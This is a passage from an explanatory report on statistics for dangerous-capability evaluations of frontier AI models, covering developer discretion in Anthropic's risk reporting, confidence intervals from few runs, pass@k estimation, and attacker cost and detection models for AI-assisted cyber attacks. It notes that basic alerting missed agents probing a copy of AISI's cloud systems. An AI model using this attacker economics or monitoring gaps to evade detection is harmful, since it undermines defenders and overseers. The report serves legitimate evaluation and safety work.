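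Anthropic also has discretion over when it has to report. Version 3 requires it to discuss the risks when it publicly deploys a much more capable model, but doesn't define public deployment. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, weeks after some partners had started using the model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this probably broke the rule. Its author is less sure whether Anthropic missed a separate 30-day deadline for models used internally, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant extra risk.

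### Outside review and rules set beforehand

Defenders of overall judgement reply that fixed rules also leave room for discretion, since the developer still chooses the tasks, budgets and number of runs. They would rather have others check the judgement. Version 3.0 requires a full outside review only when a model could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and the public report also leaves out information that readers need to assess the risk. Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold, and it judged that Mythos Preview did not meet the capability condition, though METR and the research group Epoch AI tested the model before release.

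Williams and Freund think these conditions are too narrow and that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". They still came to see the revision fairly positively, because the reports cover models used only inside the company and explain its decisions to go ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz described a similar change of mind in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He had been sceptical of the reports, but found that the August one disclosed a good deal that Anthropic could have withheld, some of it alarming.

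Reviewers can be useful only if they see the evidence and can publish what they think of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions. A few weeks later, METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that its findings depended on material they couldn't see.

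Reviewers with better access still had to use judgement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But they could separate questions that a single verdict would combine. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though it thought the models might have crossed the threshold.

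A developer can also limit its own discretion by writing down, before testing, which results would change its verdict, which failed runs it will discard and what it will do if the tests disagree. Decision-makers could still depart from the plan, but they would have to explain why. Anthropic's list of notable results for each biology test is a partial step, since it lets readers see that the evidence on Mythos Preview was divided. However, the list appeared in the same document as the scores, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic chose those levels before testing. A dated plan published before the tests would show when the levels were set. It would also protect against changes to the wider policy, which Anthropic revised four times between April and July 2026.

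## How much a handful of runs can show

A developer who writes down in advance which results would change its verdict also has to decide how many runs to do. Long agent tests are expensive, so developers usually do only a few runs, and the results are compatible with a wide range of true pass rates.

### The pass rates that fit three successes in ten

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly c successes in n runs is

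C(n, c) × pᶜ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

A confidence interval gives the values of p that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For three successes in ten runs, the lower end of the exact 95% binomial interval is the pass rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, about 65%. If evaluators calculated such intervals for many tests, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

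| Successes | 95% interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 15 in 50 | 18% to 45% |
| 30 in 100 | 21% to 40% |

The first Mythos checkpoint succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, and could therefore have been a model that rarely finished the range or one that usually did. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

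Ten runs can still settle some questions. A model with a true pass rate of 5% would get three or more successes in ten only about 1% of the time, so three successes are strong evidence that the rate is higher than 5%. They are much weaker evidence about whether the rate is above or below 50%.

The later checkpoint finished the range in six of ten runs, and the earlier one in three of ten. If the two were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts). These counts alone therefore don't show that the model improved. The later checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten runs to bring that figure below the customary 5%.

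A p-value of 0.37 doesn't mean there is a 37% chance that the model stayed the same. Bayesian methods can give such probabilities, but they need a starting assumption about which pass rates are likely. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability and a range around it. If all pass rates are equally likely at the start, three successes in ten give a 95% probability that the rate is between 11% and 61%. Under the same assumption, there is about a 90% chance that the second checkpoint had the higher pass rate.

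So the results suggest an improvement but don't establish one, and the later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence for it. If the true success rates on The Last Ones were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from that test alone.

### What a series of failures rules out

A developer trying to rule out a capability wants to know how high the pass rate could be after a test with no successes. If all n runs fail, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

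1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is one-sided because a pass rate can't be below zero and the developer only needs an upper limit. When the number of runs, n, is more than about 20, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Failures in a row | Highest pass rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten failures would therefore reassure a developer who worries only about models that succeed at least a third of the time, but would do little to reassure one who thinks that one success in 20 is dangerous.

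To bound the pass rate at 1%, the developer needs 299 runs with no successes. If one run succeeds, the developer needs 473 runs in total, with no other success, for the same bound. At AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per run, 299 runs of The Last Ones could use up to 29.9 billion tokens, more than the 25.58 billion that Bjarnason and colleagues used for all 60,000 of their software-repair runs.

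The bound applies only to the agent that the evaluator tested, not to the same model with better tools.

### How many runs a verdict needs

Under the average rule, the evaluator has to judge which side of a set level the true pass rate falls on. The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. If the level is p₀ and the true rate is p₁, the number of runs needed for 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is roughly

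n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

| True pass rate | Runs needed to show that it is below 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 45% | about 780 |

Ten runs are enough only when the model is very far from the cutoff. A model with a true success rate of 30% needs 47 runs, nearly five times as many as AISI gave Mythos Preview. Halving the distance to the cutoff roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so very close cases require more runs than any realistic budget allows.

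Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a statistical method from AISI. They give the example of a threshold at 25% correct answers and ask whether a model that scores 24.9% is harmless if one that scores 25.1% is risky. It would take nearly 1.5 million runs to distinguish a true pass rate of 24.9% from 25% with 80% power. Luettgau and colleagues criticise developers' policies for comparing single scores with fixed thresholds and want decisions to use probabilities instead. For example, a developer might apply safeguards if there is more than a 10% chance that the pass rate exceeds the threshold.

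If all pass rates are equally likely before testing, then after three successes in ten runs there is about an 11% chance that the true rate is above 50%. The developer in this example would still have to apply the safeguards, even though the model's average is well below the cutoff. A rule like this accounts for the uncertainty, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff and the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

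### How much agents' scores vary

These calculations assume only that each run succeeds or fails at random. Two large experiments suggest how much agents vary in practice. The software-repair experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature. For each combination, the best and worst single-run scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the benchmark only once could have reported the best score, the worst, or one in between.

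They calculate that detecting a true improvement of two points would take about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting one point would take 36. These numbers are lower than those for a single threshold task because each benchmark run includes 500 tasks, so much of the luck cancels out, while each run of a single task gives only a pass or a fail.

Mixed results on the same task were common. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five runs would give mixed results on 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2, a stronger agent, was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but five runs would still give mixed results on 27% of the tasks.

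Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied longer scientific work. Their agents had to find a published specialist model, such as one that predicts how RNA folds, and write the code to use it. The researchers varied the information, reasoning, checking instructions, time limit and underlying model, which gave 432 configurations. They ran each one five times on each of four tasks.

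In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished a task within the time limit on some runs but not on others. The researchers also set a minimum score for each task, clearly above what a trivial answer would get. Among the runs that met it on the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own model, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

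Repeated runs also differed in whether the agent cleared the hurdle. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0, if every configuration cleared the hurdle in exactly half its runs, to 1, if each configuration cleared it in all its runs or none. Agreement was 0.86 over the three tasks and 0.73 on the least consistent one, which was using images to estimate the distance of galaxies.

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. That figure is for telling many configurations apart. A threshold decision compares one model with a fixed line, so evaluators shouldn't adopt five runs as a general rule for it. After five runs, a single configuration's average score was still very uncertain. On the galaxy task, its 95% margin of error was typically 92% of the distance between a trivial score and the specialist model's score.

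But the amount of noise depended on how much information the agents had. With little information, most of the runs that finished the galaxy task failed to clear the hurdle. Agents with a full recipe for using the specialist model matched its score of 0.753 whenever they finished. Better elicitation can therefore make results steadier as well as higher, so an evaluator who sees very mixed results may learn more by improving the agent's instructions than by repeating the test.

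### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Repeating the same tasks gives a better estimate of how the model does on them, but the evaluator may still have too few tasks to know how it would do on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the model's true average on the tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, its average on the wider population of similar tasks.

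Suppose a test has n tasks with m runs each. Let B be the variance in true pass rates between tasks and W the average variance between runs of the same task. When the evaluator uses the score to estimate generalized accuracy, its variance is

B/n + W/(n × m)

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second. If the evaluator only wants to measure accuracy on the benchmark itself, the first term disappears because no other tasks matter.

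The results for DeepSWE-preview imply that B and W were both about 0.11, so differences between tasks and differences between runs contributed about equally. The table uses those values to compare four ways of testing such an agent.

| Test | Total runs | 95% margin for these tasks | 95% margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | ±12 points | ±17 points |
| 30 tasks, 5 runs each | 150 | ±5 points | ±13 points |
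| 30 tasks, 50 runs each | 1,500 | ±2 points | ±12 points |
| 150 tasks, 1 run each | 150 | ±5 points | ±8 points |

Running each task 50 times instead of five costs ten times as much but barely improves the estimate of performance on similar tasks. One run on each of 150 tasks gives a better estimate than 50 runs on each of 30. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) found a similar limit in real data in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. With 30 mathematics problems and five attempts at each, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because the intervals had to allow for the small number of problems.

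Cyber ranges are an extreme case. More runs of The Last Ones could show how often a model takes over that network, but not how often it would take over other small, weakly defended networks. With a single task, the evaluator can't even estimate how much pass rates vary between networks. Similarly, METR's intervals for its time horizons are wide partly because it has few very long tasks.

An evaluator who separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeats of the same question can tell which contributes more uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, gives an example from two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about tables of data, the models were fairly consistent across repeats of the same question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical fallacies,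 their results varied more between repeats and less between questions. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic questions, and extra questions for the tables.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, is a third source of uncertainty in agent tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 22 agent benchmarks ranked models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models did much better with one scaffold than with another. Most of the benchmarks the paper describes in detail had results from only two or three scaffolds, and adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability by at most 0.097.

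The choice of scaffold is probably a bigger problem for thresholds than for rankings. A scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so Hardy and colleagues rightly don't count that as an error. But those ten points could put a model over a threshold. An evaluator who has used only one scaffold can't tell how much of the score depends on it, no matter how many runs the test includes.

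### Estimating pass@k from the runs

Evaluators who use the one-success rule with a fixed number of attempts also have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The usual estimate, 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), is the share of all groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success. It is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. For three successes in ten runs and k = 3, it gives 70.8%.

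Picking the best group of k runs and reporting its result as pass@k overstates how often the model succeeds within k attempts. Suppose one of 50 runs succeeds. The correct estimate of pass@5 is 10%, since a random group of five has a one-in-ten chance of including that run. A group chosen because it includes the success would give 100%, but the evaluator needed 50 runs to find it. Splitting the 50 runs into ten batches of five and reporting the best batch is the same mistake.

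Putting the observed pass rate into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, also gives a biased estimate. If the true pass rate is 5%, pass@10 is 40%, but an evaluator who put the observed rate from ten runs into the formula would get 28% on average. This bias makes a capability easier to miss, and it arises mainly because a test with no successes gives an estimate of zero.

An unbiased estimate of pass@k can still be very imprecise. With ten runs and k = 10, the usual formula can give only 0% or 100%. With three successes in ten runs, it gives a pass@3 of 70.8%, but the exact interval for the success rate is 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a pass@3 between 19% and 96%. Evaluators should report that range next to the estimate.

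The usual formula also needs at least k runs, so ten runs can't directly give pass@100. Tironi and colleagues estimate such figures by fitting a curve to the spread of pass rates across all tasks in a test. They used five attempts per task to estimate measures of success over 60 attempts, then checked the estimates against 80 recorded attempts per task. Their average error was 1.4 percentage points on 3,600 science questions, compared with 13.7 for estimates based on each question's observed pass rate. On 30 mathematics tasks, their average error was 4.8 points, compared with 12.9.

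The method is most useful for extrapolating from fewer than k runs. With k or more, the paper recommends the usual formula. The method assumes that attempts are independent, and it was tested on reasoning questions, not on long agent tasks. A developer with one or two cyber ranges has too few tasks to estimate how pass rates vary across them.

### Partial credit

When more runs are too expensive, evaluators can try to get more information from each one by recording how far it got. A pass-or-fail score treats a run that stops at step 5 of 32 the same as one that stops at step 31. AISI counts the steps completed in The Last Ones, which let it compare models before any had completed the range.

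*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) records partial scores as well as passes and fails on 107 planning and scheduling problems. Software first checks whether the agent's plan obeys the rules, then scores its quality from 0 to 1. A plan that obeys the rules passes if its quality is above 0.4. On problems of medium difficulty, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 0.51 and 0.46 for obeying the rules but passed 37% and 22% of the problems. The partial scores suggest that the gap in pass rates came more from the quality of the plans than from following the rules. But all but one of the 14 agents were run only once, so some of the gap may be luck.

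Partial credit is weaker evidence about the threshold than complete runs. Steps vary in difficulty, and a model that always reaches step 20 may be unable to complete step 21. An average of 22 steps can come from runs that all stop at about the same place or from a mix of early failures and complete successes. Evaluators therefore need to report where each run stopped as well as the average.

Evaluators can also test the later steps separately by starting some runs partway through. Suppose an attack has two halves and the model completes each 10% of the time. Its pass rate for the whole attack is 1%, so an evaluator would need 100 runs on average to see one complete success. Tested separately, each half would take about ten runs per success. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate for the whole attack, provided that the second half starts from a position the model would have reached itself.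 If the starting position is tidier than that, the estimate will be too high.

### Stopping rules

Evaluators can also save runs by stopping once the answer is clear, but they have to decide beforehand what would count as clear. Otherwise they can keep going until they get a result they like. If a model's true pass rate is 5%, ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one success. An evaluator who adds ten more whenever the first ten all fail raises that chance to 64%. Reporting a success from this procedure as if it came from a planned ten-run test would make it look like stronger evidence than it is.

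The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this by accounting for the repeated checks in the calculation. To decide between pass rates of 30% and 50%, the evaluator starts with a ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 1.4 (0.7/0.5) and each success by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). The evaluator stops and accepts 30% if the ratio reaches 32, or 50% if it falls to about 0.2.

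With those limits, the test would wrongly place a model with a true rate of 50% below the cutoff about 2.5% of the time, and would raise a false alarm for a model with a true rate of 30% about 20% of the time. The 47-run test has similar error rates, but this test would need only about 30 runs on average if the true rate were 30%, and about 17 if it were 50%. Three successes in ten runs would give a ratio of 2.3, which is far from either limit, so the evaluator would need to do more runs.

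AISI has released a free tool called optstop that applies a similar idea to AI tests. It keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping because an estimate is precise is safer than stopping because it is favourable, although very small samples can look stable by luck.

### Pooling results from several tasks

Statistical models can make up for some of the shortage of runs by using results from related tasks, a method called partial pooling. The simplest version assumes that each task has its own pass rate, drawn from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from the whole test and uses it to adjust the result for each task. The fewer runs a task has, the more its estimate moves towards the group's average.

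Suppose the average pass rate on the other tasks is 20%, and we give that average the same weight as ten runs with two successes. A task with no successes in five runs would then get an estimate of 2/15, or 13%, instead of zero. A task with three successes in ten runs would get 5/20, or 25%, instead of 30%. Across the whole set of tasks, estimates like these are usually more accurate than the raw pass rates.

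Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES to work with fewer than 20 results per test, partly because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Their statistical models can have several levels, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and can allow for differences between scaffolds. Keller and colleagues use a related kind of model. On the science questions they tested, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it required more assumptions.

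Pooling can be dangerous when a threshold depends on one exceptional task. In the example above, a task the model solved in all five runs would get an estimate of 7/15, or 47%. That might be a sensible guess if the task were much like the others, but if it were the one realistic attack in a set of exercises, the adjustment could hide the ability the developer was looking for. Evaluators should publish the raw count for each threshold task next to the pooled estimate.

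### Official guidance

Official advice on statistics is fairly new and doesn't yet cover threshold decisions well. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether they are measuring benchmark or generalized accuracy and to disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate NIST draft, which covers how to choose, run and report tests of language models. Princeton University researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings on how reliable agents are.

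In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes the British and American governments, published *Best Practice*. It recommends power analysis, the kind of calculation that gives 47 runs for a true rate of 30% and a cutoff of 50%, and advises evaluators to choose numbers of tasks and runs that balance statistical power against cost. But it leaves tests of agents largely to other documents and doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a developer whose model succeeds in three of ten runs won't find guidance there on whether it has crossed the threshold.

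*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free program that calculates uncertainty estimates from a spreadsheet of results, including repeated runs. When an evaluator compares several models at once, evalstats widens the uncertainty intervals because more comparisons make it more likely that some difference will appear by chance.

Some official test reports already include such intervals. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published in July charts success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, on a test of developing cyber exploits. A developer could do the same for every threshold task by publishing the number of runs, the number of successes and the resulting interval.

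## How many attempts the threat allows

A developer with good estimates of pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 still has to choose which one to compare with the threshold. The choice depends on how a failed attempt affects the attacker. If a failure has no consequences, the attacker can try again, and a model that seldom succeeds may be almost as useful as one that always does. If a failure ends the attack, only pass@1 matters.

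### The chance of success before detection

Let p be the pass rate and d the chance that a failed run ends the campaign, for example because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. The attacker continues until a run succeeds or a failure ends the campaign. The chance of succeeding on the first run is p. To succeed on the second, the attacker must first fail and escape notice, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and each further run multiplies in the same factor. The whole series adds up to

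P(success before detection) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Pass rate | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | 89% | 80% |

At d = 0, any pass rate above zero eventually leads to success, which corresponds to the one-success rule with no limit on runs. At d = 100%, the attacker's chance of success is p, the single-run rate that the average rule uses. Two people who agree about the model may therefore disagree about whether three successes in ten runs are enough because they have different attackers in mind.

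Real attackers also run out of money or time. If each run succeeds with probability p and each failure ends the campaign with probability d, the chance of succeeding within k runs is p(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d). This is ordinary pass@k when d is zero. A model with a 5% pass rate has a 56% chance of succeeding within 16 runs if failures never end the campaign, but a 32% chance if one failure in ten does.

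A developer can also work backwards from the threat to a pass rate. With no limit on attempts, the attacker has an even chance of eventually succeeding when p = d/(1 + d), where p is the pass rate and d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. That pass rate is about 1% if one failure in a hundred ends the campaign, 9% if one in ten does and 33% if half do.

The formula assumes that p and d stay constant and that an alarm stops the attacker for good. But an alarm at one company may not protect the next. With a 5% pass rate and d = 50%, the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one target but an 86% chance of breaking into at least one of 20 similar targets that don't warn each other.

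### What a failure does in four cases

Searching a private copy of a program for flaws is the clearest case of retrying unnoticed. Nobody else sees the failed runs, so d is close to zero and the attacker's budget sets k.

An attacker on a live network risks an alarm with each failure, and OpenAI assumes this kind of attacker when it argues for requiring consistency. But d can vary greatly even within one network. AISI let agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, with the same defences as the real ones. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while more advanced monitoring detected some of the aggressive behaviour. A low pass rate would have given little reassurance against the first system, since failed attempts raised no alarm.

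Defenders may also struggle to connect one failed attempt with the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by four models against the same target. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, so a defence that looks for known patterns could easily miss a repeat attempt. All four models reached their first exploit after about 30 seconds, which leaves little time to react, though the time may differ in other set-ups.

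A user who can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one is an imperfect checker, so the same formula applies, with d as the share of wrong answers they accept. A novice who believes whatever the model says about a laboratory procedure has a d of 100%, so more answers won't help. If the novice can test the procedure, k is the number of laboratory trials they can run, however many versions the model writes.

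Best-of scoring can overstate the benefit of medical advice to a user who can't pick out the good answer. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, using the same total number of tokens. The share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% with one run to 78% with ten, but such a user would have gained nothing from having ten answers.

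Software can do some of the choosing. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a model combines several parallel runs into one answer, and this worked better than existing ways of combining them on six benchmarks of long tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found in a small pilot that a language model could often choose well among answers on some benchmarks. An evaluator who assumes that a novice must rely on a single random answer may therefore slightly underestimate what the novice can do, at least where the model is better at judging answers than at producing them.

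In automated research, a failed run rarely prevents another attempt, but somebody has to pay for it and check the results. The relevant measure is therefore the average output for a given amount of money and staff time. Suppose a run costs $20 and an engineer's check costs $300. An agent with a 10% pass rate then costs $3,200 per useful result on average, which may be no cheaper than giving the work to the engineer. With a 50% pass rate, the average falls to $640.

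Some research tasks are scored automatically, so an agent can keep the best of many tries with little extra effort, but the returns diminish. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to the results of research systems that ran one, two, four or eight subagents for up to 72 hours. In the fitted model, extra subagents help less the longer the system has already been running.

### What a success costs

If a failed run costs the attacker only money, the number of attempts k is the attacker's budget divided by the price of a run. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which Irregular did for GPT-5.2-Codex. If every run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p.

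Irregular argues that people misread low success rates because a person who fails repeatedly usually lacks the skill. A model may have the skill but show it only occasionally, in which case the main barrier is the price of trying again. A leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs on one of Irregular's challenges, and the company thinks evaluators should treat that challenge as practically solved because a success cost only $224.

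| Test | Pass rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's cryptography challenge | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Irregular's network challenge | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |
| GPT-5 on smart contracts with no known flaws | 0.07% | $1.22 | $1,738 |

The last row comes from Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic to study smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 contracts, in simulation only. It found two exploitable flaws, worth $1,847 each on average, for a profit of $109 per flaw. A pass rate of 0.07% would look like no ability under the average rule, yet the attack would have earned more than it cost. The profit figure could easily have been different, since it depends on only two successes of quite different value.

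These costs are as uncertain as the pass rates used to calculate them. Irregular reports rates without counts, but one success in 24 runs would give 4.16%. If that was the count, the 95% interval for the pass rate is 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000.

A developer also has to count the failed runs. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. They point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. The search also produced several dozen other findings. The cost per success was a few hundred dollars if all of them count, and almost $20,000 if only the most serious flaw does.

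Whether such sums are a barrier depends on the attacker. Irregular considers $100 or even $1,000 affordable for criminals who attack many systems and need only a few successes. At $10 a run, $1,000 buys 100 runs, which gives an even chance of at least one success if the pass rate is 0.7%. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss has millions of dollars' worth of computing and could afford more than 100,000 runs at that price. Time, detection or a shortage of suitable targets would stop that attacker long before the money ran out.

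Attackers who want money will also compare the cost with what they can take. A spy or saboteur may pay far more than a target is worth to a thief. But some thieves evidently care about small sums. Four days after an agent found the second smart-contract flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

A fixed k can go out of date quickly as prices fall. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many successes. Irregular recommends that evaluators rerun tests regularly, or publish token counts so that readers can apply current prices. It also recommends that they report what they spent on tasks the model never solved, since giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000.

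The price of computing says little about attacks where detection is expensive. Suppose an alarm costs the attacker L, because they have to find a new target and replace their tools. The expected cost per success is then

(c + (1 − p) × d × L) / p

With a 5% pass rate, $10 runs, d = 10% and L = $5,000, a success costs $9,700, of which $200 is computing. Irregular acknowledges that its measure is less useful for a state-backed group attacking one specific system, where a failure could have political consequences or permanently close off that route. The chance of success within very few attempts matters more for that group.

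### Why further attempts can add less than expected

These formulas all assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is a good assumption for fresh runs of one agent on one test task, because nothing carries over between runs. It is much less reliable for real targets or for an average over many tasks.

Early work on repeated sampling, such as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), fitted smooth curves to the share of problems that a model solves at least once as attempts increase. On any single problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt, but across a whole benchmark, the share of problems still unsolved often shrinks much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens when enough problems have pass rates very close to zero. The model solves the easy problems early, and the hard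 ones that remain take far more attempts.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that correlation between attempts could produce a similar curve, so an evaluator can't tell from the shape of an average curve whether the attempts are correlated or the tasks vary in difficulty. They should look at each task separately if difficulty varies, but change the instructions or tools between runs if the attempts are correlated.

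*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyzes the case where pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When n is large, the share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where a small α means many very hard tasks. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. The table compares tasks that all have a 30% pass rate with a mixture that also averages 30%, where α = 0.3 and β = 0.7.

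| Attempts per task | Solved at least once, identical tasks | Solved at least once, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 81% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% |

If an attacker doesn't know how hard a target is, their chance of success is an average over easy and hard targets. Each failure is evidence that the target is one of the hard ones. In this example, the expected pass rate on a target drops from 30% to under 3% after ten failures in a row, so an attacker with other targets available should move on. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows how to convert curves like these into the number of problems solved for a given cost, which is closer to what such an attacker cares about than pass@k on one problem.

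*When More Sampling Hurts* treats tasks that a model never solves as a limit on its capability that more sampling can't overcome. But an evaluator can't easily distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n runs per task can't determine pass@k for a k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. If p is the model's chance of solving a given task in one run, the runs determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across tasks, and many mixes of task difficulty share those averages but differ in pass@k. A developer who reports pass@100 from ten runs per task is therefore assuming a particular mix, and should publish the range of values that the data allow.

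An attempt against a live target can change the next attempt's chance of success. The attacker may learn from a failure, which raises the chance, or the defenders may fix the weakness, which lowers it. A test that resets the target after every run measures neither effect.

### Longer runs or more of them

The number of attempts also depends on how long each one lasts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones on four benchmarks besides HealthBench. The table shows the average share of tasks solved at the largest budget and the total budget at which ten shorter runs began to do better than one long one.

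| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

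Splitting the budget across several runs helped a lot on questions that need no tools, but only a little on long tasks, where each run has to get far enough to have a chance. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 problems in this experiment, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

Cyber ranges need especially long runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million, they would therefore expect no successes, and the model would look incapable even if it could finish the range in three of ten full-length runs.

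For easier tasks, the choice can depend on d. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If those were its pass rates on one task, 25 short runs would use as many tokens as one long run and would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the long run. But if more than about 12% of failures end the campaign, the single long run is better, provided it is no more likely than a short run to raise an alarm.

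That calculation leaves out the tasks that short runs never solve. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests choosing the run length that uses the fewest tokens per success, because very short runs rarely succeed and very long ones waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. A developer looking for the worst case should still try some longer runs, because the most efficient length for most tasks may be too short for the most dangerous one.

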